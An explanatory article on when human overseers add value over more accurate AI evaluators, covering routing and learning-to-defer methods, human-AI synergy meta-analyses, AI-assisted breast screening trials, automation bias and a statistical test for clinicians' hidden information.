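# Where human overseers still outperform AI evaluators, and how to find those cases

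## What it means for a human to add value on some cases

An AI evaluator is an AI system that judges things such as whether a scan shows a tumor, whether a post breaks a platform's rules, whether code contains a bug, or whether another AI's answer is correct. A human overseer is a person who uses their own judgment to check, replace or correct the AI evaluator's. Researchers usually compare the two by giving both the same items and measuring how often each matches the ground truth, which is a reference answer such as a biopsy result or an expert panel's verdict. On a growing number of tasks, the AI matches it more often than the human does.

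An overall comparison shows who judges better on average, but not on which cases a human judgment improves the result. A judge who is worse on average can still be better on some recognizable kind of case, and a hospital or company can divide cases between judges. Raghu, Blumer and colleagues (2019) made this point in *The Algorithmic Automation Problem*, using retinal photographs from which doctors diagnose diabetic eye disease. Doctors had an error rate of about 5.5%, compared with about 4% for an algorithm that graded every photograph. Dividing the photographs between the algorithm and the doctors lowered the rate to about 3.5%, partly because several doctors could then look at each image left to them.

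Routing means deciding case by case whether the AI, a human or both will judge. It helps when there is a niche, which is a class of cases that can be recognized before anyone knows the right answer and that get better results when sent to a human than when left to the AI.

### Four kinds of case

In an invented example, an AI and a human separately judge the same 1,000 items, and each item falls into one of four cells.

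| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Human right** | 740 | 60 |
| **Human wrong** | 160 | 40 |

Of 1,000 items, the AI judges 900 correctly (90%) and the human 800 (80%). On 60 items (6%), the human is right and the AI is wrong. These items are the complementarity region. If every item went to a judge who was right about it, whenever there was one, the pair would get 960 right. This 96% is the perfect-routing ceiling, because both judges are wrong on the other 40 items. Complementarity, which many papers call synergy, means that a human and an AI together do better than either alone. In this example, they would have to score above 90%.

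*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) calls the share of items that only the human gets right the "opportunity" and the share that only the AI gets right the "risk". Routing can improve on the better judge by at most the smaller of these two shares. In the example, the ceiling is 6 points above the AI and 16 points above the human, so routing can gain at most 6 points over the AI, the better judge.

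The ceiling overstates how much the human can add, though. On yes/no questions, a coin toss would be right on about half of the AI's 100 errors, so an AI paired with a coin has a ceiling of 95%. No routing scheme could achieve that gain, because nothing about a case shows in advance whether the coin will be right. Some of the 60 cases where only the human was right may also be lucky guesses. A high ceiling is therefore a reason to look for a niche, but only weak evidence that one exists.

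### The gain from routing

Now suppose the AI judges everything except 100 items, which people judge. If someone picks the 100 at random, people will get about 80 right where the AI would have got 90, so expected accuracy falls from 90% to 89%.

Suppose instead that someone finds a class of 100 items containing 45 that only the human gets right and 15 that only the AI gets right. On each of the other 40, both are right or both are wrong, so the choice of judge doesn't matter. Sending the whole class to the human gains 45 right answers and loses 15, which raises the total from 900 to 930, or 93%.

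The general rule takes one step to derive. Outside the routed class nothing changes, so those cases drop out of the comparison. Inside it, human accuracy replaces AI accuracy. Hence:

**gain = share of cases routed × (human accuracy − AI accuracy on those cases)**

If both judges get 30 of the 40 neutral items in the class right, humans score 75% on the class and the AI scores 45%. The class makes up a tenth of the cases, so the 30-point lead amounts to 3 points across all cases, as before.

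The formula doesn't depend on the human's overall accuracy. People could be far less accurate than the AI overall and still add value, provided they are more accurate within the class. Across all 1,000 items, only the AI is right on 160 and only the human is right on 60, but within the class those counts are 15 and 45. The formula also implies that a small class can raise the average only slightly, since a 30-point human lead on 1% of cases adds 0.3 points.

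Raghu and colleagues apply a version of the same idea to single cases. Their triage score is the expected human error on a case minus the expected AI error, and the cases with the highest scores go to the AI. In their framework, human error depends on how much effort a case gets, so a class that isn't a niche with one reader can become one with two or three. A planner who considers an automated mistake worse than a human one can also give the AI's errors extra weight, whereas plain accuracy counts both equally.

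### Why low confidence is not enough

The obvious place to look for cases where humans can add value is where the AI is unsure. An AI's confidence is its own estimate of how likely its judgment is to be right. The AI is calibrated if those estimates match how often it is right, so that 80% of the judgments it makes with 80% confidence are correct. If an AI is calibrated, anyone can find a class of cases on which it will do badly by picking the ones where its confidence is low.

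The bracket in the gain rule also depends on how well people do on the same class of cases, and they may find those cases hard too, as with a blurred scan. The evidence is mixed. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) found that humans scored 71.3% on the fact-checking items where an AI was least confident, while the AI scored 60.5%. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) found that humans scored only 28.4% on the low-confidence items in a mixed set of tasks, while the AI scored 37.7%. Routing this second class to unaided people would have made the results worse, even though the AI was wrong on most of it.

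Shared difficulty also shrinks the complementarity region. If the errors of the two invented judges were independent, the human would be right on 80 of the AI's 100 mistakes. The table has 60, which corresponds to a mild error correlation of about 0.17. Shi and colleagues measured a correlation of 0.41 between human and model errors on their eight datasets. At that correlation, with the AI still 90% accurate and the human 80%, the human alone would be right on only about 31 items, and their combined accuracy could reach at most about 93%.

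Good calibration is also not enough for routing. An AI that is right on 90% of the 1,000 items and reports 90% confidence on every one is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is useless for routing because it is the same for every item. Routing requires discrimination, meaning higher confidence on right answers than on wrong ones. Shi and colleagues found that rescaling a model's confidence to improve its calibration did not necessarily improve discrimination.

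Sending each case to whichever judge is more confident can backfire, even when the human and the AI are both calibrated. In *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024) considered fixed rules that turn the judges' calibrated probabilities into a single answer to a yes/no question. They proved that any such rule does worse than the less accurate judge in some situations, unless it essentially always follows the same judge.

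A second invented example, with 200 items, shows how this can happen. On 120 items, both judges are 80% confident and right. On 20, both are 60% confident and wrong. They disagree on the other 60. On 30 of these, the human is 80% confident and wrong, while the AI is 60% confident and right. On the last 30, the AI is 80% confident and wrong, while the human is 60% confident and right. Each judge is calibrated, with 120 of 150 items right at 80% confidence and 30 of 50 right at 60%, and each scores 75% overall. Following the more confident judge gives the wrong answer in every disagreement and scores 60%, while the perfect-routing ceiling is 90%.

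A calibrated judge who feels 80% sure is right in 80% of all such cases, but that rate may not hold on the subset where the other judge disagrees. Peng and colleagues allow one exception, which is that it is always safe to follow a calibrated judge who is completely certain. A person's job could therefore be limited to overriding the AI's obvious errors. Otherwise, someone needs data on both judges, scored on the same items, to learn where each does better.

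Such data can test three kinds of signal:

- **AI confidence** picks out the cases where the AI expects to be wrong, and it costs almost nothing to collect.
- **Human–AI disagreement** discards the cases where a switch would change nothing, but it requires a human judgment first and some way of deciding who is right.
- **Features of the case**, such as its topic, its language or the type of scan, can mark classes where the AI is wrong without being unsure.

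### What the experiments found on average

For several years the main evidence on whether humans and AI do better together came from *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a meta-analysis of 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Every experiment measured humans alone, AI alone and the two combined. The effect size was Hedges' g, the difference between two average performances, measured in standard deviations.

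Combinations of humans and AI clearly outperformed humans alone (g = 0.64), but they did worse than the better of the two working alone (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). On average, an organization would have got better results by using the stronger judge alone than by using the combination the researchers had built.

How well humans and AI did together depended heavily on which was better alone. The combination beat both when humans were better (g = 0.46) but fell short of the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54). Combining them led to losses on tasks with a fixed set of options (g = −0.27), while the gain on tasks that involved creating something was too uncertain to distinguish from zero (g = 0.19). Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation of its answer had no significant effect.

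Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate the pattern with an experiment that kept the design and the AI's accuracy (73%) the same across different tasks. People spotting fake hotel reviews scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI, which was 4 points lower than the AI alone. People classifying birds scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI. The suggested explanation is that people who are good at a task are also good at telling when to overrule the AI. This fits the results, but the meta-analysis did not test it.

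This result is less relevant to niches than the headline suggests. In more than 95% of the systems, a person saw the AI's output and then made the final decision. This arrangement, called assistance, leaves each person to work out on the spot when to trust the AI. Only three experiments assigned separate parts of the task to humans and AI in advance. Their average was positive (g = 0.22), but with an interval from −0.42 to 0.87. The negative overall average is good evidence that people left to themselves choose badly between their own answer and a stronger AI's, but weak evidence that there is no class of cases humans should judge.

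People in these experiments also had little chance to learn. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) re-examined the 74 papers behind the meta-analysis and found that only 10 had a condition in which participants learned the correct answers as they went along. Among studies that gave AI explanations, those with such feedback tended toward synergy (g = 0.3), while those without it showed clear losses (g = −0.31). No study had varied feedback experimentally, so the difference may have other causes.

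Newer AI has not changed the average result. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) used AI agents to collect experiments with generative AI, and by October 2026 it had 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers. In the 171 that allowed a comparison with AI alone, humans and AI together again did worse than the better judge alone (g = −0.35). Experiments that divided the labor between human and AI did better than the rest. That result is exploratory, but it is what one would expect if the problem is who handles which case.

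### The conditions for synergy

*When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, October 2026) works out exactly what has to happen for a human-AI combination to beat both the human and the AI alone. It considers a yes/no question with three recorded answers: the human's own, the AI's, and the final decision. The paper states three conditions.

- **Agreement:** when the human and the AI give the same answer, the final decision keeps it.
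- **Human Correction:** when the final decision sides with the human against the AI, the human is right more often than not.
- **Algorithmic Correction:** when it sides with the AI against the human, the AI is right more often than not.

Given Agreement, synergy occurs if and only if both kinds of correction hold. If the AI is more accurate overall, Human Correction alone is necessary and sufficient for synergy, because any combination that beats the AI also beats the less accurate human.

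This is another form of the gain rule. Under Agreement, the final decision differs from the AI's only where it sides with the human, so its advantage over the AI is the number of AI errors it fixes minus the number of correct AI answers it overturns. In the 1,000-item example, it fixes 45 errors and overturns 15 correct answers, so Human Correction holds. In the remaining disagreements, the decision follows the AI, which is right in 145 and wrong in 15. The combination therefore gets 130 more answers right than the human alone. Adding those 13 points to the human's 80% again gives 93%.

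Campagner and colleagues checked seven clinical studies in which doctors gave a diagnosis, saw the AI's, and made a final decision. The last two columns of the table show how many times doctors were right and wrong to keep their first diagnosis when the AI disagreed.

| Study | Doctors alone | AI alone | Final decision | Rightly stood firm | Wrongly stood firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI | 76% | 80% | 77% | 202 | 238 |
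| Heart tracings (ECG) | 59% | 70% | 66% | 71 | 102 |
| Endoscopy, bleeding risk | 73% | 83% | 78% | 410 | 649 |
| Endoscopy, bowel inflammation | 78% | 81% | 80% | 336 | 350 |
| Endoscopy, ulcerative colitis | 83% | 80% | 84% | 494 | 345 |
| Endoscopy, colorectal lesions | 77% | 73% | 80% | 954 | 251 |
| Spinal X-rays | 79% | 78% | 88% | 45 | 9 |

Synergy appeared in the last three studies, where doctors alone were at least slightly better than the AI. In the other four, the AI was better than the doctors, Human Correction failed, and the final decisions were worse than the AI's. This matches the 2024 meta-analysis, and none of the seven studies shows doctors adding value to an AI that outperformed them.

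In the knee study, at least one of the two first answers was right in 94.6% of readings, but the final decisions were right in 77%, so choosing better between the two answers could have improved accuracy.

In the four failed studies, most of the damage came from doctors rejecting the AI's answer when it was right. Doctors who were wrong when the AI was right kept their own answer in 59% to 84% of cases. Doctors who were right when the AI was wrong also usually kept theirs, 85% to 91% of the time. These counts do not fit very well with Campagner and colleagues' description of the failures as a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI makes people less and less willing to correct it. That would lead doctors to over-rely on the AI, following it when it is wrong and they alone would have been right. Instead, they tended to keep their answer either way, and with a stronger AI there are more cases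 where the AI is right and the doctor is wrong. If that reading is right, urging doctors to be more skeptical of the AI would not have helped, because they needed some way to tell when to keep their own answer and when to accept the AI's.

The X-ray study also shows that synergy can occur without Agreement. Doctors abandoned 16 correct answers that they had shared with the AI and fixed 10 shared wrong ones, a net loss of 6. In the general form of the theorem, synergy requires the net gain from each kind of correction to exceed that loss, and here the gains were 36 and 33. But the study had only seven doctors and 12 images, so it is limited evidence.

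Two other theoretical papers suggest that the conditions for a human to add value are hard to meet and may get harder. In the model of *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), an AI-assisted human can outperform both the AI and the unassisted human only while the AI's ability lies within a certain range. Above that range, it is better to use the AI alone. The range narrows as the human and the AI rely more on the same information. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) derives conditions on how human and AI errors must correlate for the two to complement each other, and reports that current models do not naturally meet them on real forecasting questions. Prompts designed to make the models err differently from people had little effect.

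## Breast screening when AI decides only the exams it is confident about

Breast screening suits experiments in routing because programs examine very large numbers of women, only about one in a hundred has cancer, and follow-up usually reveals who did. Many European programs use double reading, in which two trained readers, usually radiologists, examine each woman's mammogram (a breast X-ray). Each reader decides whether to recall her (invite her back for further tests). If they disagree, other readers make the decision, which is called arbitration. Double reading catches more cancers than single reading but takes twice the labor, and radiologists are scarce. *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (Warren, Venton and colleagues, 2026) puts the UK shortfall at 30%.

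Both readers miss some cancers. An interval cancer is one that doctors diagnose after a clear screen and before the next is due. Sensitivity is the share of women with cancer whom the program recalls, and specificity is the share of women without cancer whom it doesn't recall. Programs usually count detected cancers and recalls per 1,000 exams. Some press reports have misprinted these rates as percentages, making them ten times too high.

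Comparisons of AI with human readers that rely on old screening records are biased toward the original readers. The records contain every cancer those readers found, but a cancer that only the AI would have spotted appears in them only if a doctor diagnosed it later. Longer follow-up reduces this bias. When Warren and colleagues followed women for 39 months and included cancers found at the next screening round, double reading had a sensitivity of only 48%.

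### Learning when to defer

In 2022 Leibig and colleagues tested a scheme called decision referral on German screening records. The AI cleared exams that it confidently classified as normal, recalled women whose exams it confidently classified as abnormal, and left the rest to one radiologist, as Sossavi, Roy and Molière describe it in *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* (2026), a review of ways to fit AI into screening. AuntMinnie's *Radiologists and AI*, from a radiology news site, gives the results:

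| | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 84.6% | 91.3% |
| Average radiologist, unaided | 87.2% | 93.4% |
| Decision referral | 89.8% | 94.4% |

Decision referral beat both the AI alone and the average radiologist alone on both measures, and the AI could have cleared 63% of the exams in the larger test set. But the AI was weaker than the average radiologist, and the 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues found that combining humans and AI tended to help when the AI was the weaker of the two.

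Decision referral uses only the AI's confidence. In 2023 Dvijotham and colleagues added a comparison with clinicians' accuracy in CoDoC, a system that chooses between a diagnostic AI and a clinician. CoDoC uses a general method called learning to defer, which starts with past cases that have a recorded AI score, clinician's decision and true outcome. For each band of AI scores, the system estimates whether the AI or the clinician is right more often, and assigns the band accordingly. It then needs only the AI's score to choose between them for a new case.

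An invented example shows how this differs from sending people whatever the AI is unsure about:

| AI score | AI right | Clinician right | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–20 | 99% | 98% | AI |
| 20–50 | 78% | 88% | Clinician |
| 50–80 | 60% | 58% | AI |
| 80–100 | 93% | 85% | AI |

The AI does worst on cases with scores between 50 and 80, but it still decides them because clinicians do slightly worse. A rule based only on low confidence would have sent these cases to clinicians and reduced accuracy.

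The method needs a lot of data. If nine women in every 1,000 have cancer, a band of 2,000 exams with that average rate will contain about 18 cancers, too few to compare two good judges precisely. What the system learns also may not transfer to other hospitals. When researchers ran Google's mammography AI at 12 British sites, the scores shifted enough that its thresholds needed recalibration, according to *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*.

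### Routing by uncertainty

Sarah Verboom and colleagues in the Netherlands had their AI estimate the probability of malignancy for each exam and how uncertain that probability was. They tested the scheme on 41,469 past exams of 15,522 women, according to *AI Hybrid Strategy Improves Mammogram Interpretation* (2025), a release from RSNA, which publishes the journal *Radiology*.

The uncertainty measure that worked best was entropy. If *p* is the average probability of malignancy that the model assigns to the most suspicious region of the mammogram, the entropy is

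**−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)**

Entropy reaches its maximum of 1 when *p* is 50% and falls toward 0 as *p* approaches 0% or 100%. A probability of 20% gives an entropy of 0.72, while 2% and 98% both give 0.14. A low value therefore means that the model assigns a high probability to either cancer or no cancer. The team also tried measures that required running the network repeatedly with random parts switched off, to see how much the answer varied. Simpler measures did at least as well, according to *AI Guided Hybrid Reading Maintains Mammography Accuracy*, a detailed summary of the paper.

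The routing rule had one threshold for uncertainty and another for the probability of malignancy. If the uncertainty was above its threshold, the exam went to double reading whatever the probability. Otherwise, the AI recalled the woman if the probability was above its threshold and cleared her if it wasn't. The researchers split the women into two equal groups and used one to find the pair of thresholds that sent the fewest exams to radiologists while detecting at least as many cancers and recalling no more women than double reading had. They then tested that pair on the other group.

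| Strategy | Exams radiologists read | Cancers detected per 1,000 | Women recalled per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard double reading | 100% | 6.7 | 23.9 |
| AI decides when certain | 61.9% | 6.6 | 23.7 |
| AI alone | 0% | similar | 52.8 |

The scheme saved work and left accuracy almost unchanged. The last row gives a sense of the radiologists' contribution. Without them, the AI would have had to recall 29 more women per 1,000 to find about as many cancers. The team also tested a version that ignored uncertainty and sent radiologists only the exams with the highest malignancy scores. It matched double reading only when radiologists read 91.1% of the exams.

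The AI did much better on the exams it was certain about, with an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.96, compared with 0.87 on the exams it was uncertain about. AUC, the usual measure, is the probability that a randomly chosen exam with cancer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen exam without, so random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect ranking 1. Cancer was about as common in the certain group (9.8 per 1,000) as in the uncertain group (8.6), so the AI was not certain only about obviously healthy women.

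But these AUCs measure only the AI's performance. Radiologists probably make more mistakes on the uncertain exams too, because dense breast tissue was more common in those exams. In a Swedish trial covered below, standard double reading found 60% of cancers in extremely dense breasts, according to Diagnostic Imaging (2026), compared with 73.8% overall. If people and the AI struggled equally with the uncertain exams, sending those exams to people would have no benefit.

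The Dutch data allow a more direct comparison. Within each group, the researchers set the AI's threshold so that its specificity matched the radiologists', and then compared sensitivity. On the uncertain exams, which the entropy measure identified before anyone knew the outcome, double reading found a larger share of the cancers than the AI did. On the certain exams, double reading found 88.9% and the AI 85.4%, a difference that was not statistically significant.

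It is less clear how far that generalizes. The human side of the comparison was two radiologists plus arbitration, and the ground truth leaned toward cancers those same people had found. The AI was also weaker overall than a single radiologist, as the researchers acknowledge in a passage quoted in AJMC's *AI Assisted Mammogram Readings Reduce Radiologist Workload, Maintain Performance*. The study therefore shows that a weaker AI can recognize many of the exams on which it is not much worse than people, but it doesn't show that people can correct a stronger AI.

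Upgrading one commercial AI system helped mainly with cancers that radiologists were already finding. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared an older and a newer version of the system. The newer version gave its highest risk score to 93.5% of the cancers detected at screening, up from 87.1%, but both versions gave that score to about 45% of interval cancers.

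The AI alone would have dismissed two invasive cancers that both original radiologists had flagged. Its uncertainty about them was high (0.86 and 0.98), so the Dutch rule would have sent them to double reading. Under the rule, the AI would have confidently dismissed only one screen-detected cancer, a ductal carcinoma in situ, which is an early tumor that has not spread into surrounding tissue. The original radiologists had disagreed about that one, and arbitration led to the woman's recall.

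All the exams came from a single screening unit and one manufacturer's machines, and nobody measured reading time. If the AI takes the exams that are quicker to read, removing 38% of all exams will save less than 38% of the radiologists' hours. Some women may also find the scheme unacceptable. Of the women recalled under it, 19% would have been recalled by the AI with no radiologist involved, and Verboom notes that most women want at least one radiologist to read their mammogram.

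### Clearing low-risk exams without a human

A more cautious arrangement lets the AI clear exams but never recall anyone. Elías-Cabot and colleagues tested it in a prospective study of 31,301 women screened between 2022 and 2024. Exams the AI rated low-risk counted as normal without a human reading them, and two radiologists read the rest with AI support, as Allegretto explains in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*.

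Radiologists' workload fell by 63.6%. Detection rose from 6.3 to 7.3 cancers per 1,000 women, and recall rose from 4.8% to 5.5%. The researchers also tested whether recall was noninferior, meaning worse than double reading by no more than a margin fixed in advance. According to the abstract published by France's Institut national du cancer (2026), recall did not meet this standard, but Allegretto's article reports that it did.

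Per 1,000 women, the new strategy found one more cancer and recalled seven more women. About 13% of recalled women had cancer under either strategy, so the additional recalls found cancer about as often as the usual ones. Whether this is an improvement depends on how many false alarms a screening program will accept to find another cancer. In the subgroup screened with tomosynthesis, which builds a layered 3D image of the breast, detection and recall stayed stable while the workload still fell by 65.5%.

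Skipping exams cannot by itself find more cancers, so the higher detection rate must have come from the exams people read. Either the AI's marks helped them, or they read differently when the obviously normal exams were gone. The study changed both at once, so its results are little evidence of which mattered.

It also doesn't show how many cancers radiologists would have found among the cleared exams. A Norwegian simulation by Moshina and colleagues, using 30,724 past tomosynthesis exams, gives an idea. *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening* (Yao and Chae, 2026) reports that triage could have cut human reading by about 70% while missing 2.7% of the screen-detected cancers. In a program that detects seven cancers per 1,000 exams, that is roughly one missed cancer for every 3,700 exams cleared. People could still catch cancers in the low-risk group, but they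 would have to read thousands of normal mammograms to find one, and the AI's score wouldn't show them which exam to check.

In the triage studies that Sossavi and colleagues pooled, detection was about the same as with conventional reading (a ratio of 1.02), recalls were 11% lower, and initial readings fell by 44% to 70%. However, most of the 13 studies in their review were simulations on old records. Recalls rose in the study by Elías-Cabot and colleagues, so the lower recall rate may not hold in live screening.

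### A human reader for every exam

In the Swedish MASAI trial, at least one radiologist read every exam, and the AI's risk score, from 1 to 10, determined whether a second radiologist read it too. One radiologist read exams that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The radiologists saw the AI's marks on suspicious areas only for exams that scored 8 or higher.

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results of a trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to this arrangement or to standard double reading. Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI support and 73.8% without, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups. Interval cancers occurred in 1.55 women per 1,000 with AI support and 1.76 without. The rate was 12% lower with AI support, but the confidence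 interval ran from 35% lower to 18% higher. This met the researchers' goal of showing that the rate would not be more than 20% higher. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that the reading workload fell by 44%.

The higher sensitivity came mostly from finding more cancers at screening. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a meta-analysis, gives detection rates of 6.4 per 1,000 with AI support and 5.0 without. AI support therefore added about 1.4 detected cancers per 1,000 women but reduced interval cancers by only about 0.2 per 1,000. Because the trial assigned women at random, the two groups should have started with similar numbers of cancers. Without AI support, most of the extra cancers would probably have been found more than two years later, if at all. Earlier detection could still benefit these women, but a two-year follow-up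 can't show how much.

MASAI is strong evidence that AI and radiologists together can outperform radiologists alone. It can't show what the radiologists added to the AI, because no group's exams were read by AI alone.

Another Swedish trial, ScreenTrustCAD, comes closer to an answer because it compared several combinations of readers on the same 55,581 women. According to figures collected by Sossavi and colleagues, two radiologists detected 4.50 cancers per 1,000 women and recalled 2.93% of women. The AI alone detected 4.43 and recalled 1.55%. The AI with one radiologist detected 4.70 and recalled 2.80%. Adding the radiologist to the AI found about one more cancer for every 46 additional recalls. The AI-only figures may include some human judgment, because radiologists discussed flagged exams before deciding on recall.

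In that trial, the AI was about as good as two radiologists, and a human reader found a few cancers the AI missed. But the radiologist read every exam, and the overall rates can't show whether those few cancers were concentrated in a particular subset of exams.

### When readers overrule the AI

Another option is to replace one of the two readers with an AI and let people settle the disagreements. Warren and colleagues tested this with Google's AI on the records of 45,602 women, after exclusions, from two London screening centers, pairing the AI's decision with the original first reader's. Earlier studies had simulated arbitration, but in this one 22 readers, working in pairs, arbitrated 8,732 cases, some from the AI arrangement and some from ordinary double reading.

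Final accuracy was about the same with the AI (49.2% sensitivity and 96.8% specificity) as with two human readers (48.0% and 96.5%). The AI halved the number of initial readings of the exams it could process, but an increase in arbitrations offset some of that saving. They rose by 142% at the center that arbitrated only disagreements and by 22% at the center that already arbitrated every recall. Allowing for this, and for exams the AI could not process, the researchers estimated that total reading time would fall by about 40%.

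The arbitrators correctly overruled the AI in 2,307 (74%) of the 3,124 cases in which it had flagged a woman without cancer. They also wrongly overruled it on 93 women with cancer, so 96% of their decisions to overturn an AI recall were right. By accuracy alone, this easily meets the Human Correction condition from Campagner and colleagues.

But accuracy counts a dismissed cancer and an unnecessary recall as equal errors, even though the dismissed cancer is much worse. The arbitrators avoided about 25 false alarms for each cancer they dismissed. Some of their advantage may come from where the AI's threshold was set, because an AI tuned to flag fewer women would leave the arbitrators fewer false alarms to reject.

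The 93 dismissed cancers were mostly difficult ones. The original screening had detected only 13 of them, while 28 were interval cancers and 52 were found at the next screening round. Before arbitration, the first reader and the AI together had flagged about a third of all interval and next-round cancers, roughly twice as many as two human readers had, but arbitration removed nearly all of that lead.

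At least 36 of the 93 AI verdicts were right for a bad reason, so they shouldn't count as good judgments that people spoiled. The researchers knew the tumor's location for 84 of the women, and in these 36 the AI had marked the wrong place. A reader who looked at the mark and saw healthy tissue had grounds to reject it. In 44 others, the AI had correctly located the cancer, although in 20 of those it had also marked other areas. The remaining four women had more than one cancer, and the AI had located only one.

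The arbitrators also had information that the AI lacked. They could look at a woman's earlier mammograms, which the AI did not analyze, and readers often said that these had changed their decision. Earlier images were available for 75% of the dismissed cancers, compared with about half of all the cases that went to arbitration with the AI. Seeing no change since the last screen is usually reassuring, but for these women it may have misled the readers. (Chest X-ray experiments have tested more directly whether doctors know things that an algorithm does not.)

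ScreenTrustCAD's researchers found that radiologists were similarly reluctant to recall women whom only the AI had flagged, and AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?* quotes their two explanations. Radiologists may underestimate the AI, or the AI may respond to signs that radiologists can't easily see. The second problem would be hard to fix by telling radiologists to trust the AI more, because they couldn't tell a faint cancer from a false alarm.

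People can also filter the AI's suggestions after ordinary reading has finished. In the British GEMINI study, two readers, with a third where needed, first decided whether to recall the woman without seeing the AI's output. If they decided against recall but the AI had flagged the exam, a panel of senior readers reviewed it. The panel saw which areas the AI had marked and had instructions to recall women even for subtle changes that might indicate cancer, according to *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*.

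Warren and colleagues also looked for types of exam on which the AI did worse. The clearest candidate was images from Siemens machines, which made up only 0.9% of the AI's training data. Sensitivity on these images was 5.7 percentage points lower with the AI than with two human readers. A screening program could easily route exams by manufacturer. But only 35 of the women with cancer had Siemens images, and the confidence interval ran from 14.3 points lower to no difference.

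### What a wrong suggestion does to a reader

In arbitration, people checked alarms that the AI had raised. The AI raises no alarm for a cancer it misses, so a reader has to find that cancer unprompted.

In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) tested how well readers do this. Ten experienced readers from the British screening program read 60 cases without AI and again six weeks later with it. The researchers deliberately included 14 cancers that the AI had missed and 14 of its false alarms. With AI, the readers' median sensitivity on the missed cancers fell from 71% to 39%, while their median specificity on the false alarms rose from 21% to 39%.

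Working alone, human readers found 71% of the cancers that the AI had missed, which puts those cases in the complementarity region, where human readers can be valuable. When readers saw the AI's output, the number of these cancers they found fell by nearly half. Eye tracking suggested that readers searched less when the AI had failed to flag a cancer, though the change was small, from 0.47 to 0.44 fixations per second.

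Over-reliance may not explain the whole drop. All the readers worked first without AI and then with it. Their sensitivity fell and their specificity rose, which would also have happened if they had simply become less willing to recall anyone by the second round. The cases were also unusual in that the AI had missed 14 of the 40 cancers, and the readers had little experience with the AI. The study gives reason to worry that readers may miss the cancers an AI misses, but the 32-point drop is not an estimate of the loss in ordinary screening.

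Other evidence is more favorable to showing readers the AI's output. *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025) found that AI support improved radiologists' overall accuracy and led them to spend more time on suspicious areas and less on the rest of the breast. This is compatible with Taib and colleagues' result, because looking less at unmarked areas saves effort when the AI has marked the right place but does harm when it hasn't.

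When a screening program sends radiologists the exams the AI is uncertain about, they may rely on the AI for the exams it handles worst. As a precaution, the program could have radiologists read those exams before seeing the AI's marks. The radiologists in the Dutch study had made their decisions years earlier, without the AI, so the study's results apply to radiologists who judge the exams just as independently.

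## Whether doctors know something the algorithm does not

The readers who arbitrated in the London mammography study could look at a woman's earlier images, which the AI did not analyze. Doctors often have information that the algorithm lacks, from talking to patients, examining them and reading their notes. This may let them correct an AI that is more accurate than they are overall. Routing cases by the AI's uncertainty, as in the Dutch screening study, can miss these cases, because an AI can be confident about a patient while lacking information that would change its answer.

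### Swapping decisions between matching patients

*Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2023) presents a test for such knowledge that doesn't require anyone to say what it is. An algorithm has to give the same prediction for two patients whose recorded data are identical. If a doctor picks out the sicker one more often than chance would explain, the doctor must be using information missing from the records.

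The test has four steps:

1. Pair patients whose recorded features match, or match as closely as possible.
2. Count the errors in the doctors' real decisions.
3. Toss a coin for each pair. If it lands heads, swap the two decisions, so that each patient gets the other's. Then count the errors again.
4. Repeat step 3 many times. The p-value is roughly the share of these shuffled datasets that have fewer errors than the real one, plus half the share that tie with it.

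Four invented pairs show what a swap can do:

| Pair | Who needed the hospital | Whom the doctor admitted | Errors | Errors after a swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | First patient | First patient | 0 | 2 |
| B | Second patient | First patient | 2 | 0 |
| C | Both | First patient | 1 | 1 |
| D | First patient | Both | 1 | 1 |

Pairs like C and D have no effect on the result. Suppose 100 pairs include five like A, one like B and 94 in which a swap changes nothing. Shuffling then amounts to six coin tosses. All six pairs come out right with probability 1/64, which beats the doctors, and exactly five come out right with probability 6/64, which ties them. Counting ties as half, the p-value is 1/64 + 3/64, or about 6%, so the doctors may just have been lucky.

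Alur and colleagues applied the test to 3,617 emergency patients with acute gastrointestinal bleeding, whom doctors had either admitted or sent home. The algorithm was the Glasgow-Blatchford score, which rates a patient's risk from nine characteristics such as blood pressure, hemoglobin and liver disease. The score does not include whether the patient takes blood thinners, which can make bleeding worse. The researchers counted an admission as correct if the patient needed an urgent procedure to stop the bleeding or died within 30 days. They counted sending a patient home as an error if the patient died or was readmitted within 30 days.

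| Who gets admitted | Accuracy | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients the doctors chose | 55% | 99% | 24% |
| Everyone scoring above 0 | 53% | 99% | 19% |
| Everyone scoring above 1 | 60% | 98% | 33% |
| Everyone scoring above 7 | 79% | 73% | 84% |

With 100 pairs, the test gave the same counts as the invented example, five against one. With 1,000 pairs, each matched exactly on the nine characteristics, swapping the decisions would have added errors in 42 pairs and removed them in only two. This would almost never happen by chance, so the doctors had information that no algorithm could extract from those nine characteristics.

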